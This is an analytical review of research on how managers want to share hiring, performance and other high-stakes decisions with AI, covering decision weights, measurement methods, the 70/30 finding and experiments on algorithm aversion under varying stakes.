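# Why managers prefer human-dominant collaboration with AI in high-risk organizational decisions

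## How decisions are shared between managers and AI, and how preferences are measured

Organizations now use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that managers used to make without it, such as whom to hire, what to invest in and which supplier to choose. When researchers ask managers how they would like to share these decisions, most want AI to take part but people to keep the larger share. Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making*, found that managers would accept a split of about 70 percent for the human and 30 percent for the AI. In such an arrangement, called human-dominant collaboration, AI contributes but people have the larger weight or the final say. In AI-dominant collaboration, the AI has the larger weight or decides, and people assist or confirm. A manager may want the larger weight without the final say, or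 the final say without the larger weight.

### Three ways to share a hire

*Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) divides the ways of sharing decisions into full delegation to AI, sequential decision making, and aggregation of human and AI decisions. Suppose a company has one post to fill and two hundred applicants. Under full delegation, an AI system would read the applications, pick one applicant and send the offer. In a sequential process, the system could cut the pile to ten people, whom a manager would then interview. With aggregation, the manager and the system could each score the same applicants, and a formula would merge the scores.

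Delegation means handing a decision to another agent, human or AI, whose choice is final. A manager who delegates a hiring decision to an AI system may still have picked the system and told it what to look for, but does not review its choice.

When managers and AI decide in sequence, the order matters a great deal. If the AI screens first, the manager makes the final decision on ten people and has no say on the other 190. Shrestha and colleagues also allow for the reverse order, in which people act first and the AI works on what they pass along. The better order may depend on the case. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) gives an example from medicine. For low-risk patients, letting AI screen first reduced unnecessary treatments. For high-risk patients, AI was more useful as a second opinion after the specialist, because it made a missed diagnosis less likely. For patients in between,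 leaving AI out sometimes gave better results.

In aggregation, the manager and the AI answer the same question separately, and a rule combines their answers. Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023) call this ensembling in *Human-AI Ensembles*. The rule can be an average for numbers, such as interview scores, and a quorum or a unanimity requirement for yes-or-no answers. Combining answers can help because people and AI make different mistakes. If the manager overrates a candidate whom the AI underrates, averaging partly cancels the errors. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this can help even when the AI is less accurate than the manager. Their argument is theoretical, and in 2023 they could not point to widespread use of ensembling. *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* applied the idea to 695 profiles of real job candidates, comparing public managers' assessments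 with those of an AI. Its exploratory results suggest that combining the two may reduce ethnic bias.

### A 70 percent weight is not a veto

A decision weight is the percentage of a joint decision that belongs to the AI or to the human. *Trust and AI weight* (2025), a pair of surveys on hiring and performance reviews, explained the idea to participants with an example of two applicants. The manager gives applicant A 80 points and applicant B 90, while the AI gives A 90 and B 80. If the manager and the AI each have half the weight, both applicants score 85 and tie. If the manager has 70 percent and the AI 30, A scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 = 83 and B scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87, so B, the manager's preferred applicant, wins.

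That result depends on the manager and the AI having equally strong preferences. If the manager is nearly indifferent, scoring A at 84 and B at 86, while the AI's scores stay at 90 and 80, then 70/30 weighting gives A 85.8 and B 84.2. The AI's favorite gets the job despite the manager's larger weight. In general, when the two disagree about which candidate is better, the AI's favorite wins at these weights if the gap between the AI's scores is more than about 2.3 times (70 divided by 30) the gap between the manager's.

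With a veto, the manager could block A whatever the AI's score. But a manager with a veto may also approve every recommendation, and then the AI in effect decides. So a 70 percent weight guarantees influence on every case but not the outcome of any, while a veto lets the manager stop a particular hire, however often or rarely the manager uses it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly contrasts yes-or-no approval with a sliding scale, on which the weight given to the AI's recommendation ranges from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (full delegation).

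*Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) presents a framework for leaders centered on this distinction. In a "Centaur" arrangement, people frame the problem, direct the work and keep final authority. In a "Minotaur" arrangement, the AI drives the logic of the decision, while people supervise, handle exceptions or hold a formal power to override it. Jadad warns that an organization can drift from the first to the second without changing its committees or sign-offs. The framework is conceptual and includes no data on how often this happens. The hiring example shows how it could, because a manager who picks one person from an AI's shortlist has the final say only after the AI has ruled out nearly everyone.

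### Four ways to measure the preference

Studies measure this preference by asking people to set the AI's weight on a slider, rate how acceptable a way of sharing decisions is, or choose between a human and an AI, or by recording what people do with AI advice.

The slider gives the most exact measure, a percentage that researchers can compare across decisions. Participants in *Trust and AI weight* read the scenario with the two applicants, then answered the question "how much decision-making weight would you expect AI to have" by moving a bar between 0 and 100 percent in steps of 1. This format assumes aggregation, which Choudhary and colleagues found was little used in practice. A manager who wants AI to do nearly all the work and then wait for approval cannot express that preference on the bar. The question also asks what participants "expect", which is not quite the same as what they want.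 They had just read an example with a 50/50 split, which may have drawn their answers toward the middle.

A survey of the American public shows more clearly how much a single scale can hide. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 adults with experience of AI about tasks from nine areas of life and work. For each task, respondents rated separately how much of it the AI should do, how much collaboration it needed and how far the AI should lead. People who wanted the AI to lead also wanted it to do more of the task. After adjusting for the other answers, the researchers found no detectable relation between how much collaboration people thought necessary and how much they wanted the AI to do. Someone can therefore want the AI to do much of a task and still want a lot of human involvement. One respondent wanted the AI to find and coordinate appointment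 times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues see a general preference for this kind of bounded autonomy, though only 8.8 percent of the written answers that could be coded explicitly reserved review, approval or a final decision for the human. The respondents were also members of the public thinking mostly about their own lives, and managers deciding for a firm may differ.

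With an acceptance rating, the researcher describes an arrangement and the respondent scores it. This method works for vetoes and sequences as well as weights. Its drawback is that respondents don't have to choose between arrangements. They can approve of every arrangement, or give two of them similar scores even if they would always pick one over the other. Wheeler and colleagues collected trust ratings of this kind. On a five-point scale, people gave a human worker 3.41 on average, a human-AI team 3.43 and an AI agent alone 3.02. The AI alone clearly comes last, but the ratings don't show whether people would choose the worker or the team.

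A forced choice is one way to measure preference. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) had students play a businessperson who must assign a service either to an algorithm or to human experts. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70 percent of the time and the experts 60 percent. They received €2 for taking part and €4 more if the service succeeded, so choosing the experts lowered their expected payment from €4.80 to €4.40. The design has no middle option, so it cannot measure how much of a decision people would give to AI. It also compares AI with other people, whereas managers often weigh AI against their own judgment.

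The term "algorithm aversion" comes from this kind of choice. (Older studies use "algorithm" where newer ones use "AI".) Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, used it for forecasters who often choose a human over a statistical algorithm although algorithms forecast better. Later authors broadened the term, and several of the roughly two dozen definitions collected by Filiz and colleagues count any dislike of algorithms. Under Filiz and colleagues' own strict definition, people are averse only if they know the algorithm is better and still do not use it. The strict definition is the useful one here because it distinguishes a mistake from a reasonable doubt. Under it, a manager who gives AI 30 percent of a hiring decision, with no information about how well it picks people, is not showing algorithm aversion.

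The remaining measure is behavioral. Usually, a person makes an estimate, sees advice and then revises the estimate. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, define the weight on advice as the revised estimate minus the first estimate, divided by the advice minus the first estimate. If a manager scores an applicant at 80, sees that the AI says 90 and moves to 83, the weight is 3/10, or 30 percent. The weight is 0 if the manager ignores the advice and 100 percent if the manager adopts it completely.

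Logg and colleagues report from earlier research that people move only about 30 to 35 percent of the way toward another person's advice, although averaging the two views would usually make them more accurate. A finding that managers give AI advice about 30 percent weight therefore does not, by itself, show that they treat AI differently from a colleague. Testing that requires a comparison with a human adviser of equal quality. *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* found that 538 public managers gave equal weight to AI and human advice, but this does not show that they weighed either as heavily as their own judgment.

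Measuring observed use also has limits. The formula works only for numerical decisions, and it fails when the advice matches the first estimate because it would divide by zero. It also measures what people did after seeing a particular piece of advice, whereas the slider measures a rule they would accept before seeing any. Logg and colleagues point out that people can endorse an adviser and then fail to act on the advice. Preferences can also depend on the AI's role. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants first judged AI advisers by their answers and later picked advisers for new tasks, some of which gave the AI more autonomy. Their preferences shifted toward advisers that recommended the decision in line with their values. The later stage also let people decline AI help, so autonomy may not fully explain the shift. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*,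 Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) note that some systems, for example in robotic surgery, combine guidance, where the human decides, with delegation, so a single answer given in advance cannot describe a person who moves between the two.

### What "high risk" can mean

A decision can be risky because the firm could lose a lot of money, because people could be seriously harmed, or because the outcome is hard to predict. Often a decision carries one of these risks without the others. A large acquisition may threaten the company but injure no one. Dismissing one employee costs the firm little but can seriously harm that person. The launch of a low-cost product may have a very uncertain outcome but do little damage if it fails. In the medical example above, uncertainty was greatest for patients at intermediate risk, not those at high risk.

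A high-risk decision here is one whose failure would seriously harm the organization or people. Its stakes are how much can be gained or lost, as distinct from the probability of success. (The EU AI Act uses "high-risk" differently, as a legal classification of AI systems and their uses.) If a study raises the stakes and the uncertainty together, researchers cannot tell which of them changed people's minds. Filiz and colleagues avoided this by keeping the odds and the pay the same in six scenarios. Three could end in serious harm to others (driving, reading medical scans, assessing criminal case files) and three could not (matchmaking, choosing recipes, forecasting the weather). Any difference in results between the two sets of scenarios must therefore come from the stories rather than the odds, though the stories differ in more than the seriousness of the possible harm.

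### Three explanations and what each predicts

Trust means expecting the AI to perform well and being willing to depend on it. If managers keep the larger share because they lack trust, good evidence of the AI's accuracy should raise its share. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people generally rely more on advisers with better accuracy rates, but that it is unclear whether this works equally well for algorithms. The form of the evidence probably matters. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake, so watching an accurate AI make some errors could lower its share. Trust can also be hard to measure separately from the AI's share. One of the three questions that *Trust and AI weight* used to measure trust was "How likely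 are you to accept decision-making advice from AI?", which is close to asking how much weight the AI should get.

The control motive is the wish to decide for oneself, whoever else would make the decision. If it explains the preference, managers should also resist handing decisions to people, and proof of the AI's accuracy should do little to change their minds. A fair test needs a human and a machine of equal ability, which *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) included. Participants chose whether their own puzzle answers or an agent's would determine a third person's payment. Chance decided whether the agent was human or a machine, and the machine's performance mirrored that of the people in the room. Keeping the task equally often in both cases would suggest a control motive, while keeping it more often when the agent is a machine would suggest that something about machines affects the choice.

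When people explain their preferences, they do not always separate a desire for control from distrust of AI, and neither do researchers. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in negotiation, some participants preferred an AI adviser to an AI that would act for them because "I still have full control". Others rejected AI because "I don't trust AI bots". The paper treats both as hallmarks of algorithm aversion, but a better track record might persuade those who distrust AI without changing the preference of those who want control.

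The responsibility motive is concern about who must answer for the outcome, morally, professionally or legally. If it drives the preference, managers' answers should change depending on whom others will blame, even when the AI's accuracy and the managers' formal powers stay the same. The direction of the change is harder to predict, because managers who will be blamed whatever happens have a reason to keep control of the decision, while those who could blame the AI have a reason to delegate it. *Blame the Machine?* tested for the second possibility with 288 highly educated German residents by varying whether a personnel decision was a promotion or a dismissal. If people use algorithms to avoid blame, they should use them more readily for the dismissal. But a dismissal also does more harm than a promotion, so a difference between the two could reflect the stakes as well as the blame. Evidence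 that the AI is accurate is similarly ambiguous, because it gives managers both a reason to trust the AI and a defense if the decision goes wrong.

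## How large a share of decisions managers want to keep

In five studies, Haesevoets and colleagues questioned 1,025 managers about decisions, such as those on hiring and performance, that a human manager and a machine make together. Managers' acceptance of the arrangement rose with the human's weight in the decision until the split was about 70 percent human and 30 percent machine. As the human's weight increased further, acceptance leveled off.

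Acceptance leveled off at 70/30, so managers as a group accepted that split about as readily as splits that gave people even more weight. The 30 percent is therefore roughly the most weight a company could give AI before its managers' acceptance began to drop, rather than the share managers liked best. Later papers often blur this distinction. *Trust and AI weight*, the pair of surveys on hiring and performance reviews, describes the 30 percent in one place as what managers are "willing to accept" and in another as what employees "prefer".

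### Four groups of managers

Haesevoets and colleagues also found that managers fall into four groups. About 5 percent wanted AI to have more weight than people, 15 percent wanted an equal split, half wanted people to have most of the weight and AI the rest, and 30 percent wanted people to have full control. About half the managers therefore preferred human-dominant collaboration in the strict sense. The share rises to 80 percent if it includes those who would give AI no weight.

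An average hides these differences. Suppose the managers who want AI ahead would give it 70 percent of the weight in a decision, those who want equality 50 percent, those who want a human majority 30 percent, and those who want full human control nothing. The average AI weight is then 0.05 × 70 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.50 × 30 + 0.30 × 0 = 26 percent. A company where every manager wanted 26 percent would have the same average, and one rule could satisfy them all. With the mix of managers above, a 26 percent rule would come close to what half of them want, but it would give AI too much weight for three in ten and too little for two in ten.

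The mix of groups could also explain why acceptance levels off. Suppose each manager's acceptance falls by one point for every percentage point between the actual split and the one that manager wants. Raising the human weight from 50 to 51 percent then pleases the 80 percent of managers who want people to have more than half and displeases the other 20 percent, so average acceptance rises by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. Raising it from 75 to 76 percent still pleases the managers who want full human control, but some of those who want a human majority may already have more human weight than they want. If half of them do, the change pleases 55 percent of managers and displeases 45 percent, so average acceptance rises by only 0.1 points, even though every manager still cares about the split.

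If a company lets each manager choose how much weight to give the AI, two equally good applicants might get different results because one manager gave it half the weight and another gave it none. A single rule treats applicants alike but annoys some managers.

The 30 percent who wanted full human control may include both managers who want no AI in the process and managers who would happily use it as an adviser. On a scale of decision weights, zero means only that the AI's own verdict does not count. A manager who reads an AI summary of each application and then scores the applicants alone has given the AI no weight, though the summary may well have changed the scores.

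### Higher shares in hiring and performance reviews

In *Trust and AI weight*, participants gave AI a larger share of the weight, on average 41.7 percent in hiring and 48.6 percent in performance reviews. The difference from 30 percent is more surprising because both surveys used a slider and a scenario adapted from Haesevoets and colleagues.

The participants were MBA students at a business college in south China, who took part for course credit. The paper's abstract describes them as managers, but only 56 percent in the hiring survey and 60.5 percent in the performance survey were. The rest were ordinary employees. The scenario began by assigning everyone the role of a manager, and they answered in that role.

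Managers gave AI more weight than employees did, by an estimated gap of about 7 percentage points in both the hiring and performance surveys. The paper reports only the correlation between position and AI weight, so the gap is calculated from that correlation, the spread of the answers, and the proportion of managers. The correlation was 0.22 in the hiring survey and 0.17 in the performance survey, ignoring the sign, which depends on how the researchers numbered the two positions. The table includes the estimates for managers and employees.

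| | Hiring | Performance reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 111 | 210 |
| Managers among them | 56% | 60.5% |
| Average AI weight | 41.7% | 48.6% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Managers' average (estimated) | 45% | 51% |
| Employees' average (estimated) | 38% | 44% |
| Largest possible share who gave AI no weight (calculated) | 13% | 15% |

In performance reviews, the managers in this sample wanted a nearly equal partnership with AI. Allowing only for sampling error, the average weight they wanted AI to have was between about 46 and 51 percent across all 210 participants, so the survey is not enough to establish that they wanted people to have more weight. The hiring result is clearer, because its range of about 39 to 45 percent is entirely below half.

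These differences would affect whose choice wins when the manager and the AI disagree. If the manager's scores count for 70% and the AI's for 30%, the AI's favorite wins only when the AI's scores are more than 2.3 times as far apart as the manager's. At the average weight for hiring, 1.4 times is enough. At the average for performance reviews, the figure is 1.06, so the one with the wider gap in scores nearly always wins.

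Familiarity with AI may explain part of the gap between managers and employees. Managers said they were more familiar with AI, and people who were more familiar with it gave it more weight. After adjusting for familiarity, the correlations between position and AI weight fall to about 0.16 and 0.10, neither clearly different from zero in samples of this size, so familiarity may matter more than being a manager.

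The last row of the table is relevant to the four groups. The paper does not sort its participants into groups, but its averages and standard deviations limit how many could have given AI no weight. In the hiring survey, anyone who did so was almost 42 points below the average. If more than about 13 percent of participants had given that answer, the standard deviation would have to be larger than 16, whatever everyone else answered. For performance reviews, the limit is about 15 percent. In the study by Haesevoets and colleagues, about 30 percent of managers wanted full human control. The group that wanted to keep the whole decision was therefore at most about half as large in the newer surveys, which is more than a small upward shift by everyone.

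### What could have raised the newer figures

The 50/50 example shown before the slider pulls anyone inclined to answer 30 percent upward. If participants would otherwise have averaged 30 percent, the example must have moved that average almost 60 percent of the way to 50 in the hiring survey and over 90 percent of the way in the performance survey. The first shift is large and the second extreme, so the example is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It also can't explain the 7-point difference between the surveys, since both used the same example.

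Other parts of the scenario also discouraged participants from giving the AI a very low weight. Participants read that AI "also has decision-making capabilities" and that their company was introducing an AI agent "as your colleague", so setting the slider at zero would have meant rejecting the premise. Just before they set the weight, they also rated statements such as "I plan to collaborate with AI frequently for decision-making". They leaned toward agreement, with average scores of 4.2 and 4.3 out of 6, and may then have felt that a very low weight would be inconsistent with those answers.

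Different people answered the two surveys, so the 7-point difference between the averages may not mean that people want more AI in performance reviews than in hiring. Those in the hiring survey were about six years older on average, and 77 percent were women, compared with 47 percent in the performance survey. The performance group was also slightly more familiar with AI, but this accounts for only 1 or 2 of the 7 points if familiarity affects the weight as strongly as the correlations suggest. A fair comparison would ask the same people about both tasks, or assign each person to one at random.

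The paper acknowledges that it measured the AI weight with a single question, used a convenience sample, and relied on imagined situations that may differ from real work. It also notes that people on MBA programs tend to have similar educational and professional backgrounds. Only 27 percent of participants in the hiring survey and 39 percent in the performance survey had ever worked with AI, so most were guessing what it would be like.

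### How later papers misreport the 30 percent

Recent papers often give the preferred AI share as 25 to 30 percent, but the sources for this range are weaker than they appear. *Trust and AI weight* gives the range in its introduction as the weight that people assign to AI in managerial decisions, and cites two works by Haesevoets and her coauthors. One is the 2021 research on managers. The other, *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024), reports three studies in which UK respondents considered AI's role in public decisions, and does not cover managers or managerial decisions.

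Those respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred it to advise these human decision-makers rather than decide by itself, and found it more suitable for decisions that involve little ideology. Managers want something similar, but they are judging how much of their own job to share, while citizens are judging how someone else should decide on their behalf.

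*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) then repeats the range of 25 to 30 percent and cites *Trust and AI weight* as one of two empirical sources for it. But participants in *Trust and AI weight* gave AI 41.7 and 48.6 percent, and the paper mentioned the lower range only when describing earlier work. Anyone counting citations could conclude that several independent studies found 25 to 30 percent for managers, but the evidence from managers in this chain of citations goes back to the 2021 research, and the one newer measurement is higher.

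### Public-sector managers and their employees

*AI adoption in public administration*, an experiment with public servants that Haesevoets also worked on, compared managers with employees who have no managerial role. The managers said how willing they would be to implement AI for various internal management purposes, and the employees said how willing they would be to accept it. Both groups were generally skeptical and preferred AI in a supportive role to AI that decides jointly with people or alone.

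A purely supportive role restricts the AI more than a 70/30 split, in which an AI with 30 percent of the weight can still overturn the manager's choice. The public servants' first choice is therefore closer to that of the 30 percent of managers in the 2021 research who wanted full human control than to that of the half who wanted a human majority. Public administration may encourage more caution than business does, but the form of the question may matter just as much, since people choosing between named roles can pick "support", while people using a slider must express the same wish as a number.

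Public servants were also more hesitant about AI in practices that depend on interpersonal skills than in those that depend on technical ones. A manager may therefore want to keep different shares of different tasks, and an average across tasks can hide this variation as well as differences between people. Hiring and performance reviews require both kinds of skill, since scoring a test is technical but telling someone that their work has been poor is interpersonal. Managers who are asked for a single weight for "hiring" have to average over these parts in their heads.

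In the experiment with public servants, managers were slightly more inclined to implement extensive AI involvement than employees were to accept it, mainly for technical practices. *Trust and AI weight* found a gap in the same direction, but the two gaps may have different causes. Everyone in the Chinese surveys imagined being the manager who shares the decision. In public administration, managers would be introducing the AI, while employees would be subject to the decisions it helped make. An employee might worry about an AI-assisted appraisal for reasons that would not occur to the person carrying it out. Whatever the cause, surveys of employees would probably understate how much AI involvement managers are willing to have.

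### Types of marketing decision-makers

Leszczyński, Gaczek and Munzel (2026) surveyed 472 marketing professionals and grouped them by their approach to working with AI. They used a person-centered analysis, which looks for people with similar patterns of answers instead of asking how one answer relates to another across everyone. It produced four profiles:

- AI Trailblazers see AI as a strategic partner.
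- AI Strategists balance what AI tells them with human judgment.
- Pragmatic Adopters value the efficiency but remain cautious.
- AI Skeptics worry about their sense of control and about transparency.

This survey and Haesevoets and colleagues both found four groups by coincidence, and the groups do not match one to one. The 2021 groups differ only in how much AI involvement managers want, while the marketing profiles also differ in what people value and worry about. A Trailblazer who calls AI a partner might still want 60 percent of the weight in a decision, and a Pragmatic Adopter might let AI handle routine choices entirely because it saves time. The profiles still show that managers in the same profession disagree about AI, and that describing a typical manager leaves out much of the disagreement.

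In the survey, Leszczyński and colleagues also found that organizational support helps shape these orientations, along with preferences about collaboration, the sense of control and how well the AI's output can be explained. The share of decisions a manager wants to keep may therefore depend partly on the employer, and could change with a new job. Managers in organizations that encourage experiments with AI also reported more satisfaction with their firm's market performance. This does not show that AI improved performance, because successful firms can more easily afford to experiment, and managers' satisfaction may not match actual sales.

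### Has the preferred AI share risen since 2021?

The increase from 30 percent in 2021 to more than 40 percent in 2025 looks like a trend. A trend would make sense because Haesevoets and colleagues published their research before ChatGPT was released, when few managers had worked with AI that could discuss a decision in ordinary language. Global employee surveys show how much has changed since then, although employees are a much wider group than managers.

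The newest of these surveys, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The previous edition, reported in Akbari, Mabbott and colleagues' *Trust in artificial intelligence*, covered over 17,000 people in 17 countries. Across those 17 countries, the share of employees who intentionally used AI at work rose from 54 percent in 2022 to 67 percent in 2024, and the share who said their organization used AI rose from 34 to 71 percent.

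Employees' average trust in AI for work fell from 4.5 to 4.3 even as use grew, with a meaningful decline in 10 of the 17 countries. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that people adjusted their expectations after seeing the tools make errors. The surveys therefore give no clear reason to expect that people now want AI to have a larger share of decisions. In *Trust and AI weight*, people who trusted AI more gave it more weight, so the fall in trust might even have lowered the share they want AI to have.

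A person can use AI every day for drafts and analysis and still want to make the final decision alone. In the newest survey, 27 percent of employees never intentionally used AI at work, and 19 percent of those said one reason was that they preferred to work without it. That is about 5 percent of all employees, far below the 30 percent of managers who wanted full human control in the 2021 research, although the groups and the questions differ.

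Greater experience with AI could explain only part of the higher shares given to AI in *Trust and AI weight*. In its performance survey, people who had worked with AI gave it about 8 points more than those who had not, by an estimate from the reported correlation. In the hiring survey, the difference was only about 2 points. Even if experience caused all of this difference, moving from a workforce where nobody had worked with AI to one where everybody had would raise AI's preferred share by at most 8 points, compared with gaps of 12 points for hiring and 19 for performance reviews.

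The country is a more promising explanation. A survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 69 percent of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 37 percent in the United Kingdom and 35 percent in the United States. China was also among the countries where at least 80 percent of employees regularly used AI at work. Across the emerging economies, including China, 63 percent of employees trusted AI for work, compared with 45 percent in advanced economies. A sample from south China would probably give AI a larger share than a British or American one in any year. These participants were also business students in their thirties, many of them managers, and young, well-educated people tend to be more open to AI.

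How the question was asked may account for much of the remaining gap. The 70/30 figure marks the point where acceptance levels off, while the newer averages come from a slider that participants moved after reading about an equal split with an AI colleague. Because the country, type of sample and measure all differ, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of time. Differences in samples and wording are enough to explain the gap, and no study here shows that the same kind of managers, asked the same question, want AI to have a larger share than they did in 2021. A real increase remains possible, particularly since far fewer people in the newer surveys wanted to keep the whole decision. But those surveys also told participants that the AI was already part of the decision, which would by itself discourage them from giving it no share.

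Repeating the 2021 studies with similar managers would separate these explanations. Researchers could also show some participants an example that gives the AI 30 percent, some an example that gives it 50 percent, and some no example. If the answers followed the example, much of the apparent rise would disappear.

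## Whether the preference grows stronger when more is at stake

The 70/30 split comes from questions about decisions such as hiring, and most companies can survive a bad hire. If managers want to keep more of a decision as its stakes rise, the split understates the human share they want in a large acquisition or a plant-safety decision. No published experiment seems to have raised the stakes of a decision for practicing managers and measured how much of it they would give to AI. The closest experiments, done with students, suggest that people choose humans over algorithms more often as the possible harm grows, even when they know the algorithm is better.

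### Six services with the same odds

Filiz and colleagues expected the preference for human experts to weaken as the stakes rose. In their experiment on driving, weather forecasting and four other services, the algorithm had a 70 percent success rate and the experts had 60 percent. The researchers reasoned that people think harder about serious decisions, and that anyone who thinks hard will choose the algorithm.

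The 143 participants were students at Ostfalia University in Germany, and each saw only one of the six services. They first rated how serious the decision was, from 0 to 10, and then chose between the algorithm and the experts. A card drawn from a pack of ten determined whether the service succeeded and the student got the extra €4. The pack held seven winning cards if the student had chosen the algorithm and six if the student had chosen the experts, so students did not have to trust that the odds were real.

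| Service | Students | Average seriousness (0–10) | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 25 | 8.9 | 48% |
| Reading MRI scans | 24 | 9.4 | 46% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 22 | 8.7 | 55% |
| Matchmaking | 24 | 6.3 | 25% |
| Choosing recipes | 23 | 7.9 | 39% |
| Forecasting the weather | 25 | 5.5 | 24% |

For the three services that could end in death, injury or wrongful imprisonment, 49.3 percent of students chose the experts, compared with 29.2 percent for the other three. If seriousness made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 14 of every 1,000 such experiments (p = 0.014). For each extra point of seriousness in the students' own ratings, the probability of choosing the algorithm fell by about 4 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 7.

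But the services differ in much more than what can go wrong. Students may have found it hard to believe that a self-driving car drives better than a person, whereas computers have helped forecast the weather for decades. The cards set the odds of being paid but didn't control for what students believed about real cars. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that the serious services may also have seemed more complex or raised moral questions that the others did not.

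The researchers tried to rule out other explanations by dividing the six services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. For example, one division separated everyday activities from unfamiliar ones, and another separated tasks that call for human skills such as empathy from tasks that don't. Only the division by seriousness produced a gap with a p-value below 0.05. The next largest gap, with a p-value of 0.056, was between services that companies already automate widely and those they don't. However, this check cannot separate seriousness from anything else that divides the services in the same way. The results would look the same if students thought it wrong to let a machine decide about someone's life or freedom, however well it performed.

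Research on attitudes to AI gives good reason to worry about such differences. In a meta-analysis of consumer studies with 76,142 participants, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, that varied systematically with the domain. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes another meta-analysis of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment. Perceived capability could explain the difference between driving and weather forecasting. The need for personal treatment fits less well, since three-quarters of the students gave matchmaking, a very personal service, to the algorithm.

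The same difficulty affects surveys that compare areas of life. Wheeler and colleagues found that Americans wanted less automation in mental health, physical health and professional work than in communication and travel. Health decisions often have higher stakes than travel bookings, but they are also more private, so stakes may not explain the difference. Earlier studies also disagree about whether stakes matter. Filiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova varied how badly an algorithm's mistake hurt people, for instance by wrongly denying them a job contract or a loan, and found no effect on aversion. However, the participants had no evidence that the algorithm was the better option, and no money depended on their answers.

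### One business decision with two sets of consequences

*Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the differences between the six services as a major weakness and reports a new experiment in which only the consequences changed. In it, 150 students imagined working in the management of a large company that faced a complex decision, lacked the expertise to make it, and would follow outside advice. They could choose an experienced management consultant, who handles such decisions successfully in 60 of 100 cases, or a specialized computer program, which succeeds in 70 of 100.

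Half the students read that the decision mattered little, because turnover and profit would rise or fall only slightly. The other half read that success would improve turnover and profit significantly, while failure would cut them sharply and threaten the company's existence. Every student received €1 if the decision succeeded.

When little was at stake, 17.3 percent chose the consultant, compared with 30.7 percent when the company's survival was at stake. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Its p-value is 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and allowing for sampling error, the true increase could be anywhere from about zero to 27 percentage points. The researchers had predicted an increase, and testing only for an increase would halve the p-value to 0.028.

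Among the 99 business students the gap was much wider, with 11.5 percent choosing the consultant at low stakes and 36.2 percent at high stakes (p = 0.008). The researchers suggest that business students may be more familiar with this kind of decision. Subtracting them from the total leaves 51 other students. Among these, 7 of 23 (30 percent) chose the consultant at low stakes and 6 of 28 (21 percent) at high stakes, so the overall increase came entirely from the business students.

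The finding may apply to managers, since the business students who reacted are future managers. But their reaction could also be partly luck. The paper's hypothesis covers all students, with no separate prediction for business students, and researchers who can divide a sample by faculty, sex or age have several chances to find a striking subgroup. The result for all 150 students is the safer guide until someone repeats the experiment with business students or, better, managers.

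The participants were 22.5 years old on average, and probably few had made a decision that threatened a company. Their own stakes also stayed the same. Choosing the consultant lowered a student's expected payment from 70 to 60 cents, whether a failure would barely affect the imaginary company or put it out of business. With so little money to lose, students could easily pick the option they thought a responsible manager would pick. The researchers say varying the pay would have been pointless because each student saw only one version and would not have noticed the difference. But a student offered €100 could take the choice more seriously without knowing that others were offered €1.

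A more important limit for human-dominant collaboration is that students, as with the six services, could not decide for themselves or combine the two options. The result therefore shows only how stakes affect the choice of a delegate. Even with the company's survival in question, 69 percent chose the program. In the 2021 research, by contrast, four in five managers wanted people to have most or all of the weight, but those managers could make the decision themselves. Managers might be more reluctant to give up their own judgment than students were to give up an unknown consultant's, or less reluctant if they mainly dislike AI because it means losing human expertise.

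### When the choice threatens a loss

People generally mind losing a sum of money more than they enjoy winning the same sum, a tendency psychologists call loss aversion. High-stakes decisions often involve possible losses. Two teams have tested whether the threat of a loss makes people prefer humans or algorithms, and they reached opposite results.

Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, had 200 students earn money through a tedious coding task. Half received a €5 note and then faced an investment decision in which they could lose €3 of it. The others received €2 and could gain another €3. Both groups could end up with either €5 or €2, and both could leave the decision to an algorithm, with a 70 percent chance of the better result, or to a human expert, with a 60 percent chance. Among students facing a possible loss, 23 percent chose the expert, compared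 with 9 percent of those facing a possible gain (p = 0.007). The researchers had hoped that loss aversion would lead people to choose the algorithm for its better odds. They suggest that the students saw a loss as the more serious consequence, and reacted as in the experiment with the six services.

Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, found instead that the preference for a human was weaker when participants could lose money. Participants strongly preferred a human assistant to an AI assistant when good performance earned them money, even if the AI had outperformed the human, but they delegated to the two at similar rates when poor performance cost them money they already held. The pattern held across incentive sizes and levels of task complexity. Bockstedt and Buckman attribute it to greater situational awareness, meaning that people who could lose money were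 more alert to what was happening in the task.

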